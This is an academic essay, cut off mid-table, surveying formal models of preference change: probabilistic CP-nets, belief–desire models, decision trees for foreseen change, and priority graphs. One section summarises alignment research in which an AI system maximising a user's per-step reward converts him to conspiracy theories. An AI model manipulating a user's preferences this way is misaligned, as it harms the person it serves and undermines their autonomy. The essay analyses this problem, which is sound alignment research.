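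| vegetable | red | red | 0.014 | vegetable soup, red |
| vegetable | red | white | 0.006 | vegetable soup, white |

Fish soup with white wine is the dinner most likely to be her best, with probability 0.504 + 0.216 = 0.72. The waiter is also unsure whether her choice of wine depends on the soup at all. In four of the nets she wants the same wine with either soup, so the arrow has no effect. The other four have a total probability of 0.66, so that is the probability that her choice of wine depends on the soup.

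To find the probability that she prefers fish soup with white wine to vegetable soup with red wine, we add the probabilities of the nets that entail this preference. These are the first, second and fourth nets, and their total is 0.744. The probabilities of a preference and its reverse need not sum to 1, because some nets may leave the two outcomes incomparable. Here the reverse preference has a probability of 0.146, and the two nets that leave the dinners incomparable have the remaining 0.11.

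### Independent rows

Cornelio and colleagues concede that independence is often unrealistic, since people who prefer fish to meat often also prefer wine to beer. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers prefer fish and wine, and the other half prefer meat and beer. A PCP-net built from these proportions has 0.5 in both rows. It therefore assigns a quarter of the customers to each of the four combinations of preferences, including two that no customer has. It also puts the probability that a customer prefers fish with wine to meat with beer at 0.25, although half of them do.

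Bigot and colleagues prove that this problem never affects two outcomes that differ in a single variable. For such a pair, an acyclic PCP-net built from a group's CP-nets gives the exact proportion of people who prefer one outcome to the other. They also write that the net involves no approximation when it models one person whose preferences are poorly known. But that is true only if the observer's uncertainty is independent from row to row. A waiter who learns that a new customer prefers fish should usually raise his probability that she prefers wine, and he cannot do this with a PCP-net.

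The independence assumption also fills gaps in the evidence. In *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items*, Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini learn the probabilities from what people choose when they can have their favourite. If 80 per cent of diners order fish soup, and 90 per cent of those order white wine, two of the waiter's probabilities follow directly. The third, for the choice of wine with vegetable soup, comes from the diners who order vegetable soup. Those who order fish soup never show which wine they would want with vegetable soup, so the waiter has to assume that their preferences are like those of the other diners.

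### How hard the questions are

The most probable net is easy to find by taking the most likely ordering in each row. But its best outcome may not be the outcome most likely to be best. Suppose the waiter gives a probability of 0.6 that fish soup is preferred, 0.55 that white wine is preferred with fish soup, and 0.9 that red is preferred with vegetable soup. In the most probable net, the best dinner is fish soup with white, which has a 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 probability of being best. Vegetable soup with red has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

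For yes-or-no variables with at most one parent each, Bigot and colleagues find the outcome most likely to be best in time proportional to the number of variables. Their algorithm works from the children up to the parents. For other acyclic graphs, Cornelio and colleagues translate the task into finding the most likely combination of values in a Bayesian network, which is NP-hard in general.

Computing the probability that one outcome beats another is harder. Bigot and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even if no variable has more than four parents. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. When each variable has at most one parent, their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of variables, multiplied by a factor of up to 2 to the power 2*k*², where *k* is the number of variables on which the outcomes differ. This factor is 256 for two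 differences and 262,144 for three. Their work also gives a linear-time method for comparing two outcomes in an ordinary net of this shape, which improves on the quadratic method of Boutilier and colleagues.

The 2021 article gives bounds that are quick to compute for yes-or-no variables whose graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. For the waiter's comparison of fish soup and white with vegetable soup and red, the upper bound depends only on the soup and is 0.8. The lower bound also requires white to be preferred in at least one wine row, which gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.744, the exact answer. On randomly generated nets with up to seven variables, the lower bound was on average within 0.006 of the true probability. The gap between the two bounds was wider, averaging 0.1 to 0.2 on larger nets.

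### Updating the net

Cornelio's doctoral thesis, *Preference reasoning and aggregation over combinatorial domains in uncertain and multi-agent scenarios*, makes the clearest case for updates with the example of a couple who share a Netflix account. One prefers dramas to action films and the other prefers the reverse, but the service can detect only which films the account plays, not who is watching. It needs a description of their preferences that it can adjust as evidence arrives, without rebuilding the whole description.

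Most of the adjustments are local. Adding a variable means adding a node and its table. Removing a variable means first removing the arrows that leave its node, then the node itself. Changing a probability alters only its own row. If a new variable is not connected to the others, the outcome most likely to be best keeps its existing values and gains one for the new variable. Other changes may require a program to recompute that outcome from scratch. When circumstances fix a value, the net shrinks. If the kitchen has only vegetable soup, the waiter deletes the soup variable and the wine row for fish soup, and red is then the best wine with a probability of 0.7.

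A choice that contradicts earlier ones cannot make an acyclic PCP-net inconsistent, so updating it doesn't require deciding which old preferences to give up, as revising an ordinary CP-net does. If a customer who usually orders tea asks for coffee, the waiter can lower the probability assigned to preferring tea. The update operations specify only which table to change, and how far to lower the probability depends on what it represents.

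### A probability is not a strength

Suppose that on nine mornings out of ten a woman values tea at 51 and coffee at 50, and on the tenth she values them the other way round. Her brother values tea at 100 and coffee at 0 on nine mornings, and the reverse on the tenth. A probabilistic CP-net gives both of them the same row, with probability 0.9 for tea over coffee. If the waiter always brings tea, then on the tenth morning she loses 1 and her brother loses 100.

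A preference can likewise be very strong when its probability is near one half. If a host knows that one of two guests has a severe nut allergy, but not which one, the host gives each guest a probability of 0.5 of preferring the cake without nuts, even though the allergic guest's preference is very strong.

Cornelio and colleagues list strength as one possible reading of a probability of 0.8, though they point to UCP-nets as a format that deals with strength directly. They add that the same mathematics works for every reading on their list, which seems wrong for strength. A row with 0.8 for tea over coffee must have 0.2 for coffee over tea, but someone with a fairly strong preference for tea does not also have a weak preference for coffee. There is also no reason to multiply the strength of a preference about soup by the strength of a preference about wine.

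Probabilities can be evidence of strength if we assume that people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula of this kind, the difference between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of nine to one and a difference of about 2.2. But the formula would give this same difference for both the woman and her brother, because in this model all variation comes from closeness in value.

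### Three things that 0.9 can mean

A probability of 0.9 for tea over coffee may describe the observer's uncertainty. Perhaps nine customers in ten always prefer tea, the tenth always prefers coffee, and the waiter doesn't know which kind he is serving. Asking the customer once would tell him. Or the customer's preference may depend on something he cannot see, such as how well she slept. If he could find that out, he could add it to the net as a parent of "drink".

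The number may also describe noise in a person's answers. Suppose she always prefers tea, but one time in ten she orders coffee by mistake because she misreads the menu or isn't paying attention. An order for coffee today should then make almost no difference to what the waiter expects her to order tomorrow.

Or her taste may really have changed, so that she preferred tea for nine days and has preferred coffee since the tenth. In that case, the waiter should now bring coffee, and her earlier orders are a poor guide.

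Noise and change can both produce nine teas and one coffee over ten days, so a waiter who sets the row by counting enters 0.9 in either case. If the customer orders coffee the next ten times, the count becomes nine teas in twenty orders and the row falls to 0.45. Tea and coffee then look about equally likely for her next order, although coffee is now the obvious guess. Counting only the last ten orders would correct this, but it would discard half the evidence if the variation were only noise.

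PCP-nets can represent a person whose preferences are consistent on any one day but whose answers look circular when combined over many days. Suppose her ranking of three drinks is equally likely to be tea, coffee, cocoa; coffee, cocoa, tea; or cocoa, tea, coffee. Over many days she chooses tea over coffee two times in three, coffee over cocoa two times in three, and cocoa over tea two times in three, so an ordinary table built from her most frequent answers would be circular. A PCP-net can store the three rankings with a probability of one third each. Cornelio and colleagues note that some psychologists explain circular answers by this kind of variation.

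### How much people's answers change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured both kinds of variation in people's moral preferences, because the preferences used to train programs are usually collected only once. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks.

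When participants faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. People who took more features into account were less consistent, as were those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the variation is not just random noise.

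They also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often two sessions' models agreed beyond what chance would produce. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

| | Similar models across sessions | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
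| **Stable answers** | 147 | 49 |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 | 153 |

The 55 people with unstable answers and similar models look like cases of noise, and the 49 with stable answers and shifting models look like cases of change. This is suggestive, but a median split always produces groups, and people close to a dividing line could fall on either side by chance. Noise can also look like change, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will differ from one session to the next even if the person's values stay the same.

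The trends over time are better evidence of change. Steady noise would reduce the agreement between any two sessions equally, however far apart they were, and would leave a trained program's error rate constant across later sessions. For the 153 people who were unstable in both respects, programs trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. For programs trained on the second session, the trend fell just short of significance.

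### Could a probabilistic CP-net tell noise from change?

A single PCP-net could not distinguish a lasting change in preference from occasional variation, because it doesn't record when each choice was made. Suppose someone sees the same comparison twice in each of five sessions, choosing patient A both times in the first four sessions and patient B both times in the last. Another person sees the same comparisons and also chooses B twice, but in two separate sessions. If a row in the PCP-net stored the proportion of times each person chose A, it would contain 0.8 for both.

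A separate net for each session would do better, since a row that stayed near 0.8 would suggest noise and a row that fell from 1 to 0 would suggest change. But this would take many answers. If two answers for B fell at random among the ten, they would land in the same session one time in nine, so that pattern alone is weak evidence of a sudden change. A PCP-net also treats changes in different rows as independent, even though a person who comes to care more about children and less about waiting time changes several preferences at once.

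Single-variable rows also cannot store the kidney comparisons, because the patients in every repeated comparison differ in at least four features, some favouring one patient and some the other. If a participant has a fixed, unconditional preference on each feature, her net leaves all six pairs incomparable. Her trade-offs between features vary from answer to answer, and neither a CP-net nor a PCP-net records trade-offs.

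Even a richer format that recorded dates would not show why a preference had changed. Keswani and colleagues found that participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They point out that the participants may have been tired, in which case a program should ignore the change, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers. The same choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

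## Models that keep beliefs and utilities apart

A diner who was about to eat sushi and now refuses it may have learned something about the fish or lost her taste for sushi. Her refusal alone does not show which. A decision network distinguishes these cases because it stores her beliefs, as probabilities, separately from her tastes, as utilities. Several other models also keep the two separate.

### Ranking worlds by normality and by value

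Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change* (2008), use two rankings instead of numbers. Both rank the same set of worlds, which are complete descriptions like the outcomes of a CP-net. One orders the worlds by how normal the agent considers them, and the other by how good she thinks they are. Both rankings are complete and may contain ties.

The sushi is their example. There are four worlds, because the fish is fresh or old and the diner eats it or leaves it:

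| World | Value | Normality at first | Normality after she learns that the fish is old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, eats | best | high | low |
| Fresh, does not eat | middle | high | low |
| Old, does not eat | middle | low | high |
| Old, eats | worst | low | high |

To find out whether she prefers to eat, we compare the most normal worlds in which she eats with the most normal worlds in which she does not. At first the fish is fresh in both, so she prefers to eat. When she learns that the fish is old, we revise the normality ranking but not the value ranking. We now compare eating old fish with leaving it, and she prefers to leave it. Her tastes have not changed, since fresh sushi is still at the top of her value ranking.

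A CP-net in which freshness is a parent of eating would produce the same preference as Lang and van der Torre's model once the value of "fresh" is fixed. Their model also produces a preference for someone who knows nothing about the fish, because it lets them assume that things are normal.

If several worlds are equally normal, the comparison is between sets of worlds and can be made in three ways. On the strong reading, she prefers eating only if every normal world in which she eats is better than every normal world in which she doesn't. The optimistic reading compares the best world in each set, and the pessimistic reading compares the worst.

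### Which preferences survive a new fact

Lang and van der Torre list eight properties one might expect of such a model and work out when each holds. The first is that someone who learns she has got what she wanted should continue to prefer it. This holds on all three readings, provided the revision preserves the order among the worlds where the new fact is true and the order among the worlds where it is false.

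The second half of that condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a woman wants a job. If she doesn't get it, she will normally be poor, but in one far-fetched world she wins the lottery instead, which she would like even better than the job. She then learns that she has got the job. A crude revision rule might move all the worlds without the job to the bottom of the normality ranking and treat them as equally abnormal. Among those worlds, winning the lottery would then be as normal as being poor, so on the optimistic reading she would now prefer not to have got the job.

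The property also fails if we look only at the most normal worlds overall, as Boutilier did in an earlier proposal. Once she knows that she has the job, she has it in all of those worlds, so there is nothing to compare the job with.

Another plausible property is that learning something the agent already believed should not change her preferences. This can fail even with a sensible revision rule. Suppose a woman expects to hire a gardener and expects her garden to survive. She thinks that without the gardener it would normally die, and she would most like it to survive without the expense. She then learns for certain that the garden will survive. If the revision ranks every world in which it survives as more normal than every world in which it dies, the most normal world without a gardener is now one with a healthy garden, and she no longer wants to hire him.

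She is right to save her money if the garden will survive whatever she does, but she is making a mistake if the forecast was based on the assumption that she would hire the gardener. A normality ranking doesn't distinguish these cases, because it records which worlds are plausible and not what causes what. Lang and van der Torre show that the problem cannot arise when both options are among the most normal worlds and the revision leaves those worlds at the top of the ranking. In the sushi example, eating and not eating are equally normal, so a diner who learns that the fish is fresh, as she had assumed, still wants to eat it.

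The strong reading is the only one on which Lang and van der Torre can guarantee that preferences also survive news that is merely unsurprising. But the lack of this guarantee on the other readings looks like an advantage. Someone with no idea whether it will rain may prefer a picnic to staying at home, because a dry picnic would be best of all, and change her mind when she hears that it will rain. On the strong reading she never preferred the picnic, since a wet picnic is worse than a rainy day at home. Preferences survive such news on the strong reading partly because fewer preferences hold on that reading to begin with.

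The model's main weakness is that it leaves out all but the most normal worlds. If one plate of sushi in ten makes people ill, fresh fish is still the normal case, so the diner eats, however bad the illness would be. To weigh a small chance of a disaster against a likely pleasure, she needs numbers for both.

### Jeffrey's desirability formula

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, supplies the numbers. He builds on the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which assigns every proposition both a probability *p* and a desirability *v*. The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, then:

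*v*(*X* or *Y*) = [*v*(*X*) × *p*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*) × *p*(*Y*)] / *p*(*X* or *Y*)

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. A proposition that is certain to be true is not news, so its desirability is usually set at 0.

In one of Bradley's examples, a man wonders whether he would like a friend to invite him to lunch. The friend will serve either takeaway pizza, which the man likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely eat. Suppose he thinks an invitation has a probability of 0.5 and, if it comes, pizza and lasagne are equally likely. Let an invitation with pizza have a desirability of 6, an invitation with lasagne −10 and no invitation 2. By the formula, an invitation has a desirability of (6 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.25) / 0.5 = −2, which is lower than 2, so he would rather not be invited.

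His wife then reminds him that the friend served lasagne last time, which makes him certain that it will be pizza. To find the effect of such a change, we divide the possibilities into cases *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. If *q* is the new probability function, the new desirability of any proposition *X* is:

*w*(*X*) = Σ *v*(*X* and *Aᵢ*) × *q*(*Aᵢ* given *X*) − *k*, where *k* = Σ *v*(*Aᵢ*) × *q*(*Aᵢ*)

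Subtracting *k*, the amount by which the world has turned out better than the agent expected, keeps the zero point in place. For the man, *k* = 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Being invited now has a desirability of 6 − 4 = 2, and not being invited has a desirability of 2 − 4 = −2, so he wants to be invited.

He could also have come to want the invitation because his tastes changed. Bradley's article sets changes of taste aside, but Grüne-Yanoff derives the rule for them from Bradley's general formula by holding the probabilities fixed:

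new *v*(*X*) = old *v*(*X*) + Σ (change in *v*(*Aᵢ*)) × *p*(*Aᵢ* given *X*)

Suppose the man comes to like lasagne as much as pizza, so that an invitation with lasagne rises by 16, from −10 to 6. Given an invitation, lasagne has a probability of 0.5, so the desirability of an invitation rises by 8, from −2 to 6. The average over all the cases rises by 4, and subtracting this from everything brings the zero point back to where it was:

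| | At first | After the reminder | After the change of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of pizza, if invited | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invited, pizza | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Invited, lasagne | −10 | – | 2 |
| Invited | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not invited | 2 | −2 | −2 |

His preference for an invitation is as strong after the reminder as after the change of taste, so a record of that preference alone, even one that included its strength, would be the same in both cases. The rows above it show which change occurred. They also show what to expect if his wife was wrong and the friend is making lasagne after all. He will still want to go only if he has come to like lasagne.

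Beliefs can also change a preference without changing what the agent expects to follow from an option. In another of Bradley's examples, the friend sometimes serves lunch in the garden, and the guest has hay fever. The guest learns that the pollen count is low and starts to hope for lunch outside. The pollen affects how pleasant lunch outside would be, but not whether the friend serves it there.

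### When the rules apply

Bradley's rule for beliefs assumes that the agent's conditional preferences stay the same. Someone who prefers white wine if there is fish for dinner, and red if there is meat, should want to bring white once her hosts tell her by phone that it is fish. But people sometimes learn a fact in a way that changes more than their beliefs, and then the rule gives the wrong result. Bradley mentions learning about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, and learning that there is a snake in the house by stepping on it.

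The rules also depend on which cases we distinguish. Suppose a modeller divides the man's possibilities only into "invited" and "not invited". His wife's reminder doesn't change the probability of either, so the modeller can represent it only by making an invitation more desirable, which looks like a change of taste. Lang and van der Torre notice the same thing about the sushi. If the description of the worlds leaves out whether the fish is fresh, the diner's ranking of the worlds themselves has to change.

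They take a harder example from the logician Fenrong Liu. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality. After winning ten million dollars in a lottery, she cares more about quality. If the model's worlds include how rich she is, her values are the same and only her situation has changed, but if they don't, her priorities have changed. Both descriptions are reasonable. Whether a two-part model traces a change to a belief or a taste therefore depends on the choice of variables, and a modeller who leaves out the relevant fact will find a change of taste where there was none.

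### One changed comparison, or a whole new set of numbers

Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's model with Hansson's, which stores a person's preferences as a set of comparisons. He tests both on the diner who preferred Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and who now prefers Chinese to Afghan. Bradley's rule for tastes determines how new desirabilities for the restaurants affect other propositions, such as "we eat near the station". This does not help the diner, who needs to know what the new desirabilities are. The model is equally compatible with all three rankings that contain her new preference, including the complete reversal of her old ranking.

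Grüne-Yanoff tries two ways of adding a principle of least change to the numbers. The first counts how many options receive a new number. For three restaurants, this rules out the complete reversal, as Hansson's model does. The second adds up how far the numbers move. When the original numbers are evenly spaced, all three solutions count as equally large changes, although one of them reverses all her earlier preferences.

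The first measure also goes wrong with four restaurants. Moving the Afghan restaurant from first place to last reverses three comparisons, and moving the Chinese restaurant from third place to first reverses only two, yet each move changes just one number. Grüne-Yanoff thinks we should count comparisons, because they are what a person has to give up.

A desirability function also doesn't record which comparisons a person has made. Suppose two diners both prefer Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but only the second has ever compared Afghan with Chinese directly. Both come to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. The first diner can accept both changes and end up with the ranking Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. The second also holds an old preference for Afghan over Chinese, which conflicts with the two new ones, so she has to give up at least one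 of the three. A version of Hansson's model that does not require transitivity can represent this difference, but a desirability function can't, because it ranks Afghan above Chinese for both diners from the start.

Grüne-Yanoff concedes that his comparison puts the Bayesian model at a disadvantage, since he considers only changes of taste and the model was designed for richer information. Neither model can replace the other. Hansson's model does not represent beliefs, so it cannot explain why the man wants to go to lunch. Bradley's model cannot be applied without a complete set of new numbers, which people seldom have when they change their minds about two items on a menu.

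### Changes that the agent sees coming

People can also foresee that their preferences will change, as Ulysses did before his ship passed the Sirens. Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009) that keeping beliefs and utilities apart is not enough to deal with such cases.

Spohn starts from what he calls a local decision model, which consists of an agent at one time with her options, probabilities and utilities. A global decision model is a tree of local ones. Some nodes are chance events and some are end points. Each remaining node is an agent, the same person at a possible later stage, whose probabilities and utilities may differ in any way from those of earlier stages. According to Spohn, all the standard economic models of foreseen preference change have this form.

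The standard rule for such trees is sophisticated choice. The person works backwards from the last decisions, predicts what each later self would do, and chooses what is best for her now given those predictions. Under a rival rule, resolute choice, she settles on a plan now and binds her later selves to it. Spohn thinks that each rule is reasonable in some cases, but that the tree does not show which rule suits which case.

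His main evidence is two stories. In the first, he sees a 3,000-euro holiday in a travel brochure late in the evening and is very taken with it. He can resolve to go straight to the agency in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether his enthusiasm lasts. In the second, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers in a foreign city. He doesn't want their goods, and he can either ignore them or listen and risk being talked into buying.

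| | Holiday | Market |
|---|---|---|
| What he prefers now | buying | not buying |
| Protecting the preference | resolving to book | ignoring the hawkers |
| Leaving it to chance | sleeping on it | listening |
| What seems reasonable | sleeping on it | ignoring the hawkers |

Both stories have the same decision tree. What he now prefers has a utility of 1 and the alternative 0. If he protects his preference, he will act on it. If he leaves it to chance, there is a 50 per cent probability that the two utilities will swap. By his present utilities, protecting the preference is therefore worth 1 and leaving it to chance 0.5. By the utilities he has when he finally chooses, both are worth 1, since he will get what he then wants. Neither calculation recommends both sleeping on the holiday decision and ignoring the hawkers. Spohn claims only that a reasonable person could make both choices, not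 that they are compulsory.

Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether a change puts the person in a better or worse position to decide. Someone will be calmer after a night's sleep, but not after ten minutes with a persistent hawker. Spohn lets each person judge which of their possible states are better for deciding, since someone might have learned to trust their rare moments of excitement over their usual caution.

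### A second pair of stories

Spohn also describes two cases in which beliefs change instead of tastes. In the first, a patient has an even chance of having a serious disease. Treatment has a utility of 2 if he is ill and −2 if he is not. Going without it has a utility of −10 if he is ill and 2 if he is not. The expected utility is therefore 0 with treatment and −4 without it. A free test has a 50 per cent chance of settling whether he is ill. If it does, he can make the right choice, which has a utility of 2. If he learns nothing, he would choose treatment, with an expected utility of 0. He should therefore take the test, because its expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

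In the second case, a traveller's train leaves at either 8 or 11 in the morning, and he cannot find out which. The utilities are the same as the patient's, with going early in place of treatment. He can write both times down. If he doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that he will forget one overnight and become convinced of the other. He should obviously write them down. Spohn holds that both cases have the same tree, so that no rule can recommend both the test for the patient and writing the times down for the traveller.

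But the trees differ, because in the one Spohn specifies, the probability of becoming convinced of something false is zero. This is right for the test, but the traveller wants to write the times down precisely because he might become convinced of the wrong one. If forgetting has nothing to do with when the train leaves, he will be wrong in half the cases where he is convinced. The probability that he forgets the early time is 0.25, and he then goes late, which is worth −4 on average. In every other case he goes early, which is worth 0. Not writing the times down is therefore worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1, and writing them down is worth 0. Ordinary expected utility gives the right advice to both the patient and the traveller, so Spohn's argument depends on the holiday and market examples.

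### Adding a variable for being reasonable

Cadilhac and colleagues reply that a global decision model fails because it cannot assign a value to the kind of person one is. They give the agent a CP-net with a variable for whether he acts reasonably, which he prefers to do. In the holiday case, he prefers to buy, and if he is reasonable and wants to buy, he prefers to wait. In the market case, he prefers not to buy, and if he is reasonable and doesn't want to buy, he prefers not to listen. Each net yields the choice that seems right. If he wakes up no longer enthusiastic about the holiday, the method for revising CP-nets reverses his preference about buying.

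The new variable does less than it appears to. Nothing about the word "reasonable" implies that a reasonable person waits. The modeller has to enter "waiting over not waiting" as a row of the table, and could just as well have entered the opposite. If we replace the names with letters, the two nets are also identical:

| | Holiday | Market | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variable | reasonable ≻ not | reasonable ≻ not | *r* ≻ *r′* |
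| Second variable | buy ≻ not buy | not buy ≻ buy | *b* ≻ *b′* |
| Third variable, given the better values of both | wait ≻ not wait | not listen ≻ listen | *d* ≻ *d′* |

The stories differ in whether *d* exposes his present preference to change or protects it. Spohn's tree includes this information, but the CP-net does not.

The variable could also go into the tree. Cadilhac and colleagues object that global decision models offer no rewards at intermediate nodes. But only one path leads to each end point of a tree, so the end point's utility can include a bonus for anything that happened on the way. Suppose acting reasonably is worth an extra 0.6 to the agent. By his present utilities, sleeping on the holiday is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, against 1 for resolving to book. Ignoring the hawkers is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, against 0.5 for listening. In both cases he makes the choice that seems right.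 With a bonus of 0.4 he would resolve to book the holiday, so the tree also shows how much he has to care about being reasonable, which a CP-net does not.

Spohn concedes that a finer tree might separate his two stories, but he expects that someone could then construct a subtler pair of stories for that tree, and so on without end. The bonus does not refute him. It has to go to different actions in the two stories, and to know which ones, the modeller must already have made the judgement Spohn thought was missing, about which positions are better or worse for deciding.

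The holiday might be less puzzling if the man's enthusiasm in the morning is evidence of how much he would enjoy the trip. Sleeping on it would then give him information, much as the test does for the patient. His enjoyment would be an uncertain event in the tree, and waiting would have value without any bonus. The hawkers' patter, by contrast, is poor evidence of how much he would like a carved elephant. Spohn stipulates that tastes change, not beliefs, but the intuition that waiting is wise may come partly from doubting this.

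### Whose preferences should count?

The problem becomes more pressing when somebody else controls the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that acts on behalf of a person and can also affect what she wants. They extend the Markov decision process, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state, by adding a parameter *θ* that determines the person's current reward function. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each action *a* can change both the state *s* and *θ*, with probabilities *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

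The same step can therefore have a different reward under each value of *θ*, and someone has to decide which one to use. Treating *θ* as part of the state would not remove this choice. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one has a reward of 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, the total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it grows with every further step. A system that maximises this total will convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change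 that cannot be undone. If the person would be better satisfied on average after the change, by more than some fixed amount, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each step | encourages the system to make her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | ignores all her earlier objections |
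| The person's at the start | can lock in old preferences |
| Those she would have had without the system | the system cannot help her improve on them |
| The person's at each step, without altering how her preferences develop | may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person's at each step, looking only one step ahead | less capable, and can still favour harmful influence |
| One evaluation chosen as correct | somebody has to choose it |
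| All of them, each at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing | may leave the system nothing to do |

Relying on the person's original preferences is not enough, although it looks safest because the system would seem to gain nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his original ambition would encourage him to write and keep encouraging him even after he wanted to stop.

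The last answer in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence only when every version of the person would accept it. Under it, the system must do nothing for Bob, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory. They conclude that all eight answers either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

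They also observe that the same influence can seem desirable if one keeps the mathematics of Bob's case but changes the story, so the formal structure alone may not determine what the system should do. This is very close to Spohn's observation that his tree does not determine whether to sleep on a decision.

Part of the difficulty is that Carroll and colleagues let *θ* stand for anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Bob may want conspiracy theories because he now believes they are true. If he has always wanted to be well informed, his ends have not changed, and we can object to the system on his own terms because his new beliefs are false. A model that stored his beliefs separately would let us make this objection. It would not help with Derek, who is not mistaken about what a poet's life is like once he is living it. His two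 selves want different things, and correcting their beliefs would not make them agree.

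## Models that derive preferences from ranked reasons

Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A separate reward function for each stage of his life can represent the reversal, but not what attracts him to poetry now or what would put him off it later. *Changing for the Better* (Liu 2008) examines the reasons for preferences and how preferences change, the two questions that von Wright had left aside. The questions are connected because, if a description lists the properties for which someone prefers one thing to another, a large change in her preferences may correspond to a small change in that list.

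### Ranking houses by their properties

Liu and the logician Dick de Jongh use the example of Alice, who is buying a house. She cares about its cost, quality and neighbourhood, in that order. Each is a yes-or-no matter for her, so the cost is good if the house is within her budget and bad otherwise. Suppose five homes are for sale:

| Home | Within budget | Good quality | Good neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
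| Terraced house | yes | yes | no |
| Cottage | yes | no | yes |
| Flat | yes | no | yes |
| Bungalow | yes | no | no |
| Villa | no | yes | yes |

To compare two homes, Alice finds the most important property that one has and the other lacks. The home that has it is better, whatever their other properties. This gives the ranking:

terraced house ≻ cottage ~ flat ≻ bungalow ≻ villa

Alice need not rank all her properties. A priority graph is a set of properties in which some are more important than others, and some pairs may be unranked. Home *x* is at least as good as home *y* if, for every property that *y* has and *x* lacks, *x* has a more important property that *y* lacks. If Alice puts cost first but cannot rank quality against neighbourhood, the terraced house becomes incomparable with both the cottage and the flat, and the rest of her ranking stays the same.

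If she sets no priorities, one home is at least as good as another only if it has every property the other has. Van Benthem and Grossi, in *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs*, call this the subsumption-based ranking. On this ranking, the villa is incomparable with every other home, because it alone is over budget and each of the others lacks something the villa has.

In *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002), Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens studied a more general form of the rule, where each item in the priority order can be a whole preference relation. They proved that this lexicographic rule is the only way to combine preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for voting. Arrow showed that, with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship satisfies his conditions. The lexicographic rule is close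 to a dictatorship, because the top property decides every comparison between homes that differ on it.

Comparing things by their properties can lead to circular preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison she finds the other two pairs equally attractive. The circle arises because her judgements of equality are not transitive. For example, she finds the first green ball as attractive as each of the other two, but prefers the second to the third. With yes-or-no properties, two boxes are equal on a property only if both have it or both lack it, so a finite priority graph never produces a circle.

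Properties can combine several variables, which lets priority graphs express rankings that CP-nets cannot. Take the diner who wants her wine to match her main course. If her most important property is "the wine matches" and the next is "the main course is meat", she gets:

meat, red ≻ fish, white ≻ meat, white ≻ fish, red

A priority graph can represent any ranking, including one with ties or incomparable outcomes. For each outcome *z*, we add the property "at least as good as *z*", and we set no priorities among these properties. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity *x* has every such property that *y* has. If it is not, *x* lacks the property "at least as good as *y*", which *y* has. But these properties only restate the ranking and are not reasons for it.

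### Adding and removing reasons

Suppose Alice injures her leg and now needs a home without steps, which only the flat and the bungalow offer. Or suppose she comes to like gardens, and every home has one except the flat and the terraced house. The table shows the effect of each change on her original ranking:

| Change to the list | New ranking |
|---|---|
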